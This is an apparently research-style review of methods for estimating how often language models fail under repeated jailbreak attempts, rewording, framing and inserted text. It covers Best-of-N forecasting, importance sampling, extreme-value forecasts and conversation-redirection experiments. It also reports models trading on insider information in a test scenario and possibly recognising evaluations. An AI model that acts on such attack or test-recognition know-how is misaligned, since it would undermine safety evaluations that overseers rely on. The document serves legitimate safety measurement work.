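Running thousands of tries on every request takes a lot of compute, so *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) predicts the result from fewer. Estimating the chance of at least one failure in $N$ tries as $1-(1-\hat\theta)^N$, where $\hat\theta$ is the request's observed failure rate, can understate the risk. A request that never failed in 100 tries would count as having no risk, even if it would fail once in 500.

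They instead estimate how the failure probabilities are distributed across requests, using a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. What matters for large $N$ is its shape near zero. After $N$ tries, the requests that have not yet failed are mostly those with a failure probability below about $1/N$. If the share of requests with a probability below $x$ is proportional to $x^a$ for small $x$, the share still standing after $N$ tries is proportional to $N^{-a}$. So if $U_n$ is the share still standing after $n$ tries,

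$$U_N \approx U_n\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}.$$

For example, if $a = 0.3$ and 40% of requests have not failed after 100 tries, about 20% will not have failed after 1,000.

The chance that any single request survives $N$ tries falls exponentially. The average across requests falls more slowly because many requests have very low failure probabilities, and these make up more and more of the survivors as $N$ grows. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) gives this explanation for 159 harmful requests to several leading models and for mathematics problems.

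Feng and colleagues tested three attacks on two models, with two judges. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simple approach. In one case, the simple approach predicted 65%, their method predicted 89%, and the true rate was 88%. Switching to the other judge raised the true rate in that case to 98%, a much larger difference than the forecast's typical error.

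Their results also show why comparing attacks at a single number of tries isn't enough to rank them. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another after one try but a higher one after 15.

The method assumes that every request fails eventually, because a Beta distribution gives no weight to a failure probability of exactly zero. It would therefore overestimate the long-run count for the model in the example whose risk is confined to 1% of prompts. It also forecasts only the results of more tries on the same requests, not how a model will respond to new ones.

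### How often a single prompt fails

Forecasting the worst of many new prompts requires each test prompt's failure probability. If a prompt fails once in 10,000 tries, 500 ordinary samples will usually contain no failures. Angell and colleagues therefore use importance sampling. They sample answers from an altered copy of the model that is more likely to give harmful ones, and then correct for the alteration. Scherlis and Belrose used the same technique to find long directions in weight space.

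Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $x$ and $q(x)$ the probability that the altered copy does. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the judge finds the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The estimate from $k$ answers of the altered copy is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Suppose half of the copy's answers are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimated failure probability is then $0.5/5000$, or 1 in 10,000. The copy has to resemble the original closely. Harmful answers that the original would almost never give add almost nothing to the estimate, and the estimate is usually too low if the copy rarely gives the harmful answers that the original does give. Angell and colleagues therefore choose among many altered copies, some of which blend in the original or switch back to it after the first few words.

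The method got about the same results as ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This could be checked only for failure probabilities large enough to measure with 10,000 ordinary samples. The smallest estimates, such as $5 \times 10^{-12}$ for one request to Phi-4, are far below that range and may be much too low. The method also requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a model they can reach only through a web page.

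Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. Many paraphrases changed a request's failure probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated failure probability was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase.

They confirmed the general pattern with ordinary sampling on 100 requests. Llama gave a harmful answer within 100 tries to 11% of the requests in their original wording and to 61% in the wording estimated to be the worst. A failure probability measured for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how firmly a model refuses the request.

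From the 7,725 estimates one can calculate how bad the worst of $n$ new prompts is likely to be. Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of prompts whose failure probability is at most $\tau$. If the new prompts are independent draws from the same distribution, all $n$ stay at or below $\tau$ with probability $F(\tau)^n$, so

$$\Pr[\text{worst of } n \text{ exceeds } \tau] = 1 - F(\tau)^n.$$

If 1% of prompts exceed $\tau$, the worst of 100 has a 63% chance of exceeding it, and the worst of 500 has a 99% chance. Angell and colleagues estimated $F$ from 30% of the prompts and predicted the other 70% well. But if they split the prompts at random, as they describe, paraphrases of the same request ended up in both sets, which made the test easier than predicting new requests.

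The formula also can't predict anything worse than the worst prompt already tested. For any $\tau$ above that prompt's score, the measured $F(\tau)$ is 1, so the predicted risk is zero however large $n$ is.

### Beyond the worst prompt in the test

Going further requires an assumption about how the tail continues. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) base theirs on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a thousand years from a century of records. They aim to predict how a model will behave over tens of thousands of prompts from tests with 100 to 1,000.

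They convert each prompt's failure probability $p$ into a score

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises with $p$ and spreads out small probabilities. Extreme value theory shows that for a wide class of distributions, the highest scores follow a simple pattern. The score exceeded by one prompt in $n$ grows in a straight line with the logarithm of $n$:

$$\psi_n \approx A + B\ln n.$$

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $\ln p$ by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 fails with probability $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 with probability $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, so the line predicts about $10^{-2.7}$, or 1 in 460, for the worst in 10,000, and about 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000.

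They compared this with a *log-normal* fit, which assumes that the scores of all prompts follow a bell curve. Ordinary prompts mostly determine the bell curve's position and width, while the straight line uses only the worst prompts. They generated up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured the probability that four versions of Anthropic's Claude would give a particular harmful answer. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was too high or too low by a factor of ten.

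| Forecast | Extreme-value line | Log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Worst prompt, all test sizes | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Worst prompt, from 100 test prompts | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Worst prompt, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Share of prompts above a set failure probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The extreme-value line is better, especially with more test prompts, but an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 50. The errors are also uneven. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten. If this figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must be off by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

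The log-normal fit underestimated the worst prompt 72% of the time, and the extreme-value line did so 34% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Measuring the probability of one fixed answer takes little compute but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, at least 100 for each of 10,000 prompts, and searched them for a keyword that signaled a harmful answer. The average forecast error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about when the worst prompt would produce harmful answers in more than half of attempts. The estimates of Angell and colleagues could reduce the compute needed for such tests on models whose weights are available.

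The straight line may also miss a sudden change in the tail. In the example with concentrated risk, a test with 100 prompts has a 37% chance of including none of the dangerous 1%. Every measured failure probability would then be zero, leaving no tail to extend. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to reach the extreme tail and that the forecasts are sensitive to which ten prompts happen to score highest.

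In principle, these forecasts lie between the share of perturbations a model absorbs and the smallest perturbation that flips its values. With $n = 1$ they describe a typical prompt, and as $n$ grows they approach the worst prompt the distribution can produce. But the largest test by Jones and colleagues had 100,000 prompts per substance, while people send language models billions of prompts a day. Jones and colleagues also assume that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. An attacker who adapts to the model's answers draws from a different distribution and may find prompts that random sampling would almost never produce.

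Jones and colleagues also applied the method to behaviour closer to values than refusal. They wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different jobs and personalities, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself. The method's forecasts for the worst system prompt were off by an average of 0.06 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. In tests where no system prompt had made the bad option the more likely choice, the errors rose to 0.19 and 0.28. For averages over sets of ten questions, the two methods were about equally accurate. These forecasts are much more accurate than those for dangerous substances, but a model's choices between two options may not match what it does when it has to act.

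## Moral verdicts under rewording

People ask language models for moral verdicts, such as who was in the wrong in a quarrel or which patient to treat first. A model with settled values should give the same verdict however the question is worded. Several studies from 2026 tested this and found that most verdicts survive small edits, but many flip when a rewrite changes how the story is told. Some of these flips are justified, because it is hard to reword a moral dilemma without also changing the dilemma itself.

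### Eleven ways to retell a quarrel

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 quarrels from forum posts written between January and March 2025, to reduce the chance that the posts were in the models' training data. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in eleven ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then produced 129,156 verdicts. A verdict counted as a flip if it differed from the verdict the model gave most often in three runs on the original post.

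| Edit | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Change a trivial detail | 6.9% |
| Remove a minor sentence | 7.9% |
| Add an irrelevant sentence | 8.1% |
| Narrator reports that others approve | 9.1% |
| Narrator expresses guilt | 10.5% |
| Narrator says the other person always acts this way | 10.6% |
| Narrator claims to have done nothing wrong | 11.0% |
| Narrator reports that others disapprove | 11.6% |
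| Narrator admits to having acted this way before | 12.1% |
| Retell in the first person, without the forum's jargon | 21.3% |
| Retell in the third person | 27.3% |

Small edits probably cause some verdict flips. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat flips from the three smallest edits as noise because the three runs disagreed in 8.3% of cases even on unedited posts. But that figure overstates the noise in comparing one new verdict with a reference, since three runs have more chances to disagree than two verdicts do. GPT-4.1 also flipped 7.3% of its verdicts after these edits, although its three runs disagreed in only 3.9% of cases.

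Pressure from the narrator sometimes backfired. In one post, the narrator questioned a girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. When the post ended by asking for a verdict, three of the four models blamed no one. When it ended with "I don't think I did anything wrong here" instead, three models switched to blaming the narrator.

The two retellings are harder to interpret. The posts were already in the first person, so the first-person version mainly removes the forum's jargon, for example by replacing "AITA" ("Am I the asshole") with "Am I at fault". The models also got different instructions for the retellings, with new names for the verdicts. Instructions alone can have a large effect. On unedited posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions to the system prompt changed 22.5%. That test used equal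 numbers of each main verdict, so it contained more fragile cases than the full collection, but the new instructions may still account for many of the retellings' flips. Moving from first to third person raised the flip rate by only six points.

Longer reasoning barely made verdicts more consistent. Claude 3.7 gave the same verdict under all three sets of instructions in 67.8% of cases without extended thinking and 69.2% with it.

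### Verdicts that were already close

Flips are more common where a model was already undecided. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each model 15 times on 200 unedited posts and measured how evenly its verdicts were spread with the *normalized entropy*

$$-\frac{1}{\ln 5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} p_k \ln p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of runs that gave verdict $k$. It is 0 if all runs agree and 1 if the five verdicts are equally common. A split of ten runs to five gives about 0.4. At that value, the fitted models predict that 35% to 55% of verdicts flip after an edit, compared with 15% to 25% when the runs are almost unanimous. The correlation between entropy and flip rate ranges from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 0.37 to 0.71.

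Flip rates also varied by type of verdict. They were 54% for verdicts that blamed no one, 51% for those that blamed everyone, 30% for those that blamed only the narrator, and 9% for those that blamed only the other party. These rates can't all be averages over the eleven edits, because that would imply an overall flip rate of at least 18%, and the paper reports 12.4%, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the numbers. Of all the flips, 58% changed whether the narrator was blamed at all.

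A flip rate depends on the choice of dilemmas as well as on the model. A model will look less stable on close cases than on clear ones, because a smaller perturbation can flip its verdict on a close case.

### What a plain paraphrase does

To tell whether a particular kind of rewording matters, we need to know how many verdicts any rewording would flip. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Framing Matters* using plain paraphrases, made by translating a text into another language and back. Their 24,070 cases each offer two options and come from moral dilemmas, emergency medicine, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. They took the majority of ten answers as a model's decision.

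They then tested three kinds of framing. *Value-tinted narration* retells the scenario to emphasize one value, such as security or care for others. *Temporal slicing* describes one option by its immediate effects and the other by its long-term effects. *Vividness* turns one option into an action scene, so "censor the post" becomes "hit censor, stopping it from spreading". The table shows the flip rate for each framing, followed by the rate for paraphrases of the same part of the text.

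| Framing | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Average excess, six model families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-tinted narration | 39.9% / 18.0% | 36.3% / 21.4% | 47.2% / 21.5% | 21.3 points |
| Temporal slicing | 30.2% / 23.3% | 23.0% / 15.9% | 37.9% / 19.8% | 8.6 points |
| Vividness | 17.4% / 18.5% | 8.6% / 11.3% | 14.0% / 14.0% | about 0 |

Without the baseline, vividness would seem to flip up to a sixth of decisions, but a paraphrase with no framing flips about as many.

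The excess doesn't isolate the effect of framing, however, because Hwang and colleagues designed every frame to favour the option the model had not chosen, whereas the paraphrases favoured neither. Part of the excess may come from this difference, since a targeted change usually has more effect than a random one. Most of the models were also small, though GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed the same order of framings.

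Other evidence suggests that paraphrases do less harm. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) paraphrased 262 choices, such as whether to first shelter a dog wearing a raincoat or an unframed watercolour, and found no reliable shift in how often four models put the dog, or its counterpart in the other choices, first. But that rate can stay the same while individual answers flip in both directions. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) describes this for science questions, where swapping easily confused words left each model's accuracy almost unchanged but changed about fifty of its answers.

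### No violations in 27,000 runs

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reconstructs an insider trading scenario from 2023, and some models in the study did not flip at all. Each model plays Alpha, an automated trading system at an invented company. Alpha has non-public information that management would not approve of trading on, and the study tests whether it trades anyway.

In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) altered this scenario in nine ways. Seven of the alterations changed one element each: the name of the AI system, the company, the manager, the stock or the tools, or else the formatting or the wording. The other two combined several of these changes. The researchers ran each version 300 times per model.

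The gap between the highest and lowest violation rates across versions was 48.7 percentage points for Qwen3 235B, about 71 for DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Small 3.2, and 88.7 for Llama 3.3 70B, which never traded illegally under certain company names. With 300 runs per version, the standard error of each rate is at most 2.9 points, so chance can't explain these differences. But the gap can't shrink as one tests more versions, and it doesn't show how often rewording changes a model's rate by that much.

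Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B produced no violations in 27,000 runs. If the runs were divided evenly, each model was tested on only about 30 versions, 300 times each. Even if those versions were a random sample, the result would show only that fewer than about 10% of similar versions would regularly produce a violation.

Libert and colleagues suggest that these models may have a robust disposition against insider trading, or that training may have taught them to recognise this published scenario and refuse. Rewording the scenario can't show which explanation is right, because every version keeps a structure the model could recognise.

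They therefore wrote three new dilemmas, about a chemical spill, a sale to a confused elderly customer and a bank's data policy, and gave five paraphrases of each to nine models, most of them newer. At a single level of stakes, paraphrasing alone moved Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices by up to 99 points and GPT-5.4's by up to 97. These models come from the same developers as the three that never violated, which makes recognition more plausible. But both options in the new dilemmas are defensible, whereas insider trading is illegal, so a model could waver on the dilemmas and still be firm about insider trading.

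Some versions of the new dilemmas had one clearly better option. In the bank scenario, GPT-5.4 chose it almost every time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it in about 72% of runs. Claude's errors came from a strong tendency to disclose details, even after the legal team had said that the documents contained mistakes. Testing many rewordings of an unpublished scenario as clear-cut as insider trading would better distinguish between the two explanations.

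Evidence on how knowing about tests affects models' behaviour is also mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that models that learn about evaluations in training may behave more safely, even if they never mention being tested. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. It still calls test recognition the blind spot of any behavioural measurement. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. Recognition can also make a model look worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave badly because it has noticed that it is in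 a simulation where its actions have no consequences.

### How large is a change of wording?

Unlike a change to the weights, which has a length, a change of wording has no agreed size. The simplest measure is *edit distance*, the smallest number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into another. This measure does not account for meaning, so adding "not" to a sentence counts as a single edit even though it reverses the sentence, while a faithful retelling may replace nearly every word.

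Models offer another measure. An embedding model $E$ turns a text into a list of numbers, and the *cosine distance*

$$1 - \frac{E(x)\cdot E(x')}{\|E(x)\|\,\|E(x')\|}$$

is small when the lists for two texts point in similar directions. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests limits of 0.05 to 0.2 for paraphrases, but notes that embedding models disagree about which texts are close. Distances between the inputs themselves can be even less informative. In *Prompt Geometry* (2026), short messages that differed by single-token replacements were almost equally far apart, whichever words had changed.

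A third approach is to ask another language model whether the meaning is the same. Tran compared all three measures on 313 pairs of texts. The language model's verdicts had a correlation of 0.57 with embedding similarity and $-0.37$ with edit distance. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) found that cosine distance was mostly uncorrelated with human ratings of how strong a rewording was, while a language model's ratings were closer to the human ones.

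A judge can be wrong about whether a rewrite keeps the original meaning, and its yes-or-no answer doesn't measure how large the change is. Tran's judge accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France". It also often treated an added persona or emotional plea as a change of meaning, which would exclude much of what people write when they ask for moral advice.

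*Brittlebench* (2026) avoids part of the problem by requiring each rewording to keep the same correct answer and all the information needed to reach it. This works for science questions, but a contested dilemma has no agreed answer. Using the model's own verdict instead would be circular, because any flip would then count as proof that the rewording had changed the meaning.

### When a verdict ought to flip

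Changing the narrator can alter the facts a judge has to go on. If someone in a quarrel writes "she ignored me all evening", that is one side's claim, and a careful judge may discount it. A neutral third-person account presents the same claim as fact. It also removes any remorse or self-pity in the narrator's voice. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their retellings can subtly change who seems to have acted, what they intended and how close the people seem. Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict, but one noticed unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8.

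The change is larger when the model itself is acting. *ABHBench* (2026) casts models as an android that must decide whether to shoot, and rewriting the same scenes in the third person changed their decisions. A person can consistently approve of an act and still refuse to do it, so the two versions are arguably different questions.

A rewrite can pass a check on the facts and still change them. In one dilemma from Hwang and colleagues, sacrificing a child would certainly prevent a disaster that might end civilisation. The retelling received the top score for preserving the facts, but it describes the sacrifice as "the one action that will prevent it", while the original leaves open that there are other ways. Anyone who accepts such a sacrifice only as a last resort should answer the two versions differently. Temporal slicing flipped 79% of Llama's decisions about emergency patients, compared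 with 42% for paraphrases, but it may also have changed relevant facts, since the right decision in an emergency often depends on how soon something happens.

Wording experiments can separate some justified changes in a model's verdicts from arbitrary ones. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked models to allocate care between patients and offered a neutral third option. Models chose that option in 79% of trials when it was worded "decide randomly", 78% for "leave it to chance" and 74% for "flip a coin", all of which give the patients equal chances. The share fell to 59% for "decline to choose", which has a different meaning. Added information also changes verdicts. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), most models became 5 to 15 points more likely to break a rule when the context gave a reason to break it.

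In some tests, a model makes a mistake if its answer stays the same when the question is reworded. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, describe a friend who could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In one version, the question is whether you will have your friend do it, and in the other, whether you will stop your friend from doing it. Anyone with a settled view about the deer must answer yes to one and no to the other. Across 218 such pairs, Gemma-3-12B answered no to both versions in 55% of cases, and Gemini-2.0-Flash did so in 6%. Gemma would be rated the more stable model if the score only counted changed answers.

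Training against flips can make a model's verdicts more consistent without improving its judgement. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that training reduced how often a model's verdict flipped when the options changed places, from 14.3% of cases to 6.6%. But the model still sided with whoever told the story, even when the two sides gave opposing accounts, almost as often as before (44.0%, down from 45.3%). The same concern applies to a method by Hwang and colleagues that steers a model's internal signals and cut Llama's average flip rate from 28.6% to 13.2%. The lower rate isn't necessarily an improvement if some of the original flips were responses to changed facts.

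### Whose rewordings the share samples

The share of rewordings that leave a verdict unchanged is a volume estimate of the same form as basin stability. Here $\delta$ is a rewording, $L$ is the verdict, and the volume is the probability that $L$ stays the same when $\delta$ is drawn from $\rho$, the rule that produces the rewordings.

In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, 87.6% of the verdicts survived, averaged over all eleven edits. Six of the edits add pressure from the narrator, three are small changes and two are retellings. Giving these three groups equal weight lowers the share to 85.8%. Counting only small changes raises it to 92.5%, and counting only retellings lowers it to 75.7%. Each of these figures is correct for a different $\rho$.

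Sampling more dilemmas makes such an average more precise but does little to show how stable any one verdict is. Each dilemma has only eleven rewrites, so the standard error of its survival share can reach 15 percentage points, even if the rewrites were independent draws. The average can also hide a fragile minority, as it does with jailbreaks. Verdicts on 38% of the dilemmas survived small edits but flipped when the dilemmas were retold.

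In both large studies, language models wrote the rewordings. Gemini followed eleven fixed instructions, and Hwang and colleagues used another model to discard rewrites that seemed to distort the facts. Their sample therefore represents what some models write and another approves. People who describe their own quarrels leave out awkward facts, add irrelevant ones and write in dialects that a model might not imitate. Someone who dislikes the first verdict may also keep rephrasing the question until they get a verdict they prefer. The survival share for random rewordings can't predict how soon such a deliberate search will produce a flip.

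## Pushing a running conversation: how much text it takes and whether the change lasts

A running conversation is the closest case to basin stability in the original sense, because someone can disturb it, let it continue and check whether it returns to its earlier state. A moral verdict is a single answer, so it has no later turns in which to flip back.

Kaplanski did this with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model continued a short opening text by up to 120 tokens, then continued the resulting longer text, and so on for 30 steps. Halfway through, Kaplanski inserted a passage of 5 to 400 tokens, or up to 3,000 in later runs. The passages contained no instructions. They came from late steps of other runs, so they read like something the model might have written if the run had gone differently.

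### From text to end states

Counting flips requires a label for where each run ends up. Kaplanski used an embedding model to turn the last 4,000 characters of the text, about six or seven continuations, into 1,536 numbers. A standard statistical method reduced these to the ten combinations that vary most, and a clustering algorithm sorted the results into 12 groups of similar texts. A run's end state is the group it is in at the last step.

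Each opening text also has two runs without any insertion. A treated run counts as a *raw switch* if it ends in a different cluster from the first of these untreated runs. Random sampling can also make the two untreated runs end in different clusters, and the rate at which this happens is the *stochastic floor*.

The term *half-effect dose* comes from pharmacology, where it means the dose that produces half of the maximum effect or a response in half of the subjects. Here it means the number of inserted tokens at which half of the runs switch. The table shows results from 200 treated runs per dose.

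| Inserted tokens | Raw switching | Points above the floor | Jumped and stayed in the new cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 7 | 3.5% |
| 50 | 51% | 16 | 7% |
| 80 | 57.5% | 23 | 3.5% |
| 200 | 62% | 27 | 13% |
| 400 | 67% | 32 | 16% |

The raw switching rate reaches half at about 40 tokens, or roughly two sentences, and levels off near 67%. Three ways of fitting the curve put the half-effect dose at 36, 41 and 52 tokens, but the 95% interval for the last runs from 8.5 to 242. The interval is so wide because the opening texts came from only five families, which gave different results. In a smaller test with ten runs per dose, switching rose from 10% at 20 tokens to 90% at 200 among philosophical openings, but never passed 40% among emotional ones.

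The floor changes what the 40 tokens mean. Undisturbed twins already ended in different clusters 35% of the time, so an insertion of that size added only about 15 percentage points. Kaplanski also looked for a dose that adds 50 points and found none, but this is a demanding test, because the floor leaves only 65 points to gain. Toxicologists have a similar problem when some untreated insects die during an experiment. They divide the excess deaths by the share of untreated insects that survived. The same correction at 400 tokens gives

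$$\frac{0.67 - 0.35}{1 - 0.35} \approx 0.49.$$

The longest of these insertions redirected about half of the runs, assuming a redirected run never ends in its twin's cluster by coincidence.

The passage's content mattered as well as its length. In a pilot with 50 runs per condition, 54% of runs switched after a passage from another run was inserted, 24% after an off-topic paragraph, and 18% after 70 random words. The last two rates are below the 35% floor, but inserting text is unlikely to make twins more alike. The floor probably varies between experiments, so it should be measured in each one.

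### Flips that last

Raw switching compares two runs at the end, so it doesn't show whether the insertion moved the treated run at the time. Kaplanski therefore also recorded each treated run's cluster just before the insertion, at the insertion and at the last step. A run *jumps* if its cluster changes at the insertion. It *escapes* if it jumps and finishes outside its original cluster, and it *stays* if it jumps and finishes in the cluster it jumped to. Whether a run escapes or stays depends on when the experiment stops, as with finite-time basin stability.

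The table shows these rates for runs in which the model could always read the entire text so far.

| Inserted tokens | Jumped | Escaped | Stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 41% | 31% | 18% |
| 400 | 68% | 53% | 29% |
| 600 | 85% | 69% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 69% | 41% |
| 1,500 | 94% | 79% | 51% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 74% | 32% |
| 3,000 | 96% | 78% | 41% |

The half-effect dose is about 40 tokens for a raw switch and 400 for an escape. For staying in the new cluster, it is between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, since the 51% rate at 1,500 tokens has a 95% interval of 41% to 61%. The drop at 2,000 tokens seems to come mostly from stopping the runs at step 30. When Kaplanski continued the runs for another 50 steps, the rate at 2,000 tokens rose from 31% to 46%, close to the rates at 1,500 and 3,000.

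The jumps are partly an artifact of the measurement. An insertion of 1,000 tokens is about 4,000 characters long, which fills the whole stretch of text that determines the cluster. At that dose and above, a jump only means that the inserted passage belongs to a different cluster from the text before it. The end states avoid this problem because the model wrote all of the last 4,000 characters itself. But an undisturbed run may also leave its cluster between step 15 and step 30, and the escape rates don't subtract these cases, so they probably overstate how many runs the insertion itself moved permanently.

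Repeating one passage was less effective than using several different ones. At doses of 1,500 tokens or more, 74% to 79% of runs escaped after a string of different passages, but only 54% to 58% did after one passage repeated to the same length. The number of tokens is therefore only a rough measure of how strong a push is.

### What the loop remembers

Many applications drop the oldest part of a long conversation. Kaplanski imitated this by keeping only the last 12,000 characters, and reports that about 36% of runs escaped after a 400-token insertion and 16% stayed in the new cluster. Neither rate reached 50% at any dose up to 400 tokens. Kaplanski's explanation is that the loop loses the inserted text and returns to its old course.

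The published figures don't support this explanation well. Of the 200 runs at 400 tokens, 69 (34.5%) jumped. Of those, 32 stayed, 24 moved on to a third cluster and 13 returned. So 56 runs (28%) escaped, and the reported 36% is higher than even the share that jumped. Also, a 400-token passage is only about 1,600 characters long, and the model wrote roughly 9,000 more characters after it, so the whole passage was still within the last 12,000 characters.

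Much of the difference between the two memory rules probably comes from something other than forgetting, such as different cluster boundaries in the two experiments. With limited memory 35% of runs jumped, and with the full history 68% did, but at insertion the text was still short enough that neither loop had dropped anything. Among the runs that jumped, about four fifths escaped under each rule.

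A more direct test does show that memory matters. In some runs, Kaplanski showed the model the passage for a single step and then removed it, keeping only what the model wrote in response. The table compares this with leaving the passage in, using a dose of 200 tokens and 50 runs per cell. It includes two loops in which the model's latest output replaces the whole text instead of being added to the end.

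| Task and update rule | Switched, passage left in | Switched, passage shown once |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the text, keep everything | 70% | 36% |
| Paraphrase, keep only the latest output | 98% | 18% |
| Summarise and negate, keep only the latest output | 92% | 12% |

In the first loop, removing the passage reduced switching to about the floor. In the other two loops, a passage that stays in replaces the model's output and becomes the entire state, which makes these loops look extremely fragile. This is like lifting the ball into another valley, which doesn't measure the height of the ridge. The same was true of very large pushes to the ring of oscillators.

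This does not reduce the risk to real systems. An assistant that periodically replaces its history with a summary can lose its original instructions if hostile text gets into the summary, even if the model would have firmly resisted the same text in a full conversation.

Kaplanski also tested a loop in which the model played both a curious user and a helpful assistant. The raw switching rate was 62% with five tokens of off-topic text and 58% with 400. Kaplanski concludes that dialogue is easy to redirect. But the rate would also fail to rise with more text if dialogues often diverge by themselves, and the 35% floor comes from the loop that continues a text, not from dialogue.

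### Style is not values

These clusters are a poor measure of values. In the text-continuing loop, they differed mainly in register, based on another language model's reading of samples from them. The registers included sentimental stories, policy discussions, empathetic reflections and technical tutorials. A run can therefore switch clusters without any change in values, for example by turning from a story into a tutorial. It could also turn cruel and still be in the story cluster. The results also depend on the clustering method. At 400 tokens with limited memory, the share of runs that stayed in the new cluster was 10% with four clusters, 16% with twelve, and 40% with a method that chooses the number of clusters itself. Nearly all of the evidence comes from one small OpenAI model. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, showed the same broad pattern, but Kaplanski did not measure half-effect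 doses for it.

A few studies have tested whether a change in values themselves lasts. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) instructed two open models to strongly value or strongly reject benevolence, then asked them 100 questions without repeating the instruction. The effect faded towards neutral in both cases, slightly faster for rejection. This may not be a return to the models' original values, because neutral is the middle of the scoring scale and the models might not have scored there without the instruction.

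*Model vs. User* (2026) found a similar pattern in conversations that set one value against another. In two of three models, the value that researchers tried to instil was strong early on and receded well before the end. Conversations without steering changed too, from a strong expression of the assistant's own leaning to a milder one closer to the user's. A fading value is therefore evidence of recovery only when compared with an unsteered conversation at the same turn.

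Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that something does pull conversations back. At each turn $t$ they measured $D_t$, the KL divergence between a model's word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which served as a standard for keeping to the user's goal. It levelled off instead of growing without limit. They then fitted

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$$

and interpreted a negative $b$ as a restoring force, with an equilibrium at $-a/b$. But a negative $b$ doesn't require one. If $D_t$ merely fluctuates at random around a fixed level $D^*$, an unusually high value will on average be followed by an ordinary one. The expected change is then $D^* - D_t$, which gives $b = -1$ although nothing pulls the conversation back.

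The reminders in the same study are better evidence. When Dongre and colleagues restated the goal at the fourth and seventh turns, divergence usually dropped at once, but in some cases it then rose again. In those cases the conversation drifted away from the goal after a reminder had pushed it closer, so the state a conversation returns to may not be the one its developers want.

### Pressure and precedent

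Newer models are good at resisting meaningless changes to a conversation, but not at resisting arguments. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine leading models on judgments such as whether a text was safe, toxic or written by AI, using mostly borderline items. Repeating the question, adding a string of 64 random characters or swapping the order of two arguments changed 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. Because these changes carry no information, those rates are a floor against which to measure the effect of arguments.

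About 27% of verdicts changed in one turn after a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed. Repeating the claim soon had no further effect. When another language model wrote a new objection each turn, about 20% of verdicts had changed after the first turn and about half after the tenth. Claude 4.6 Opus was the least affected by meaningless changes but the fourth easiest to persuade under sustained pressure.

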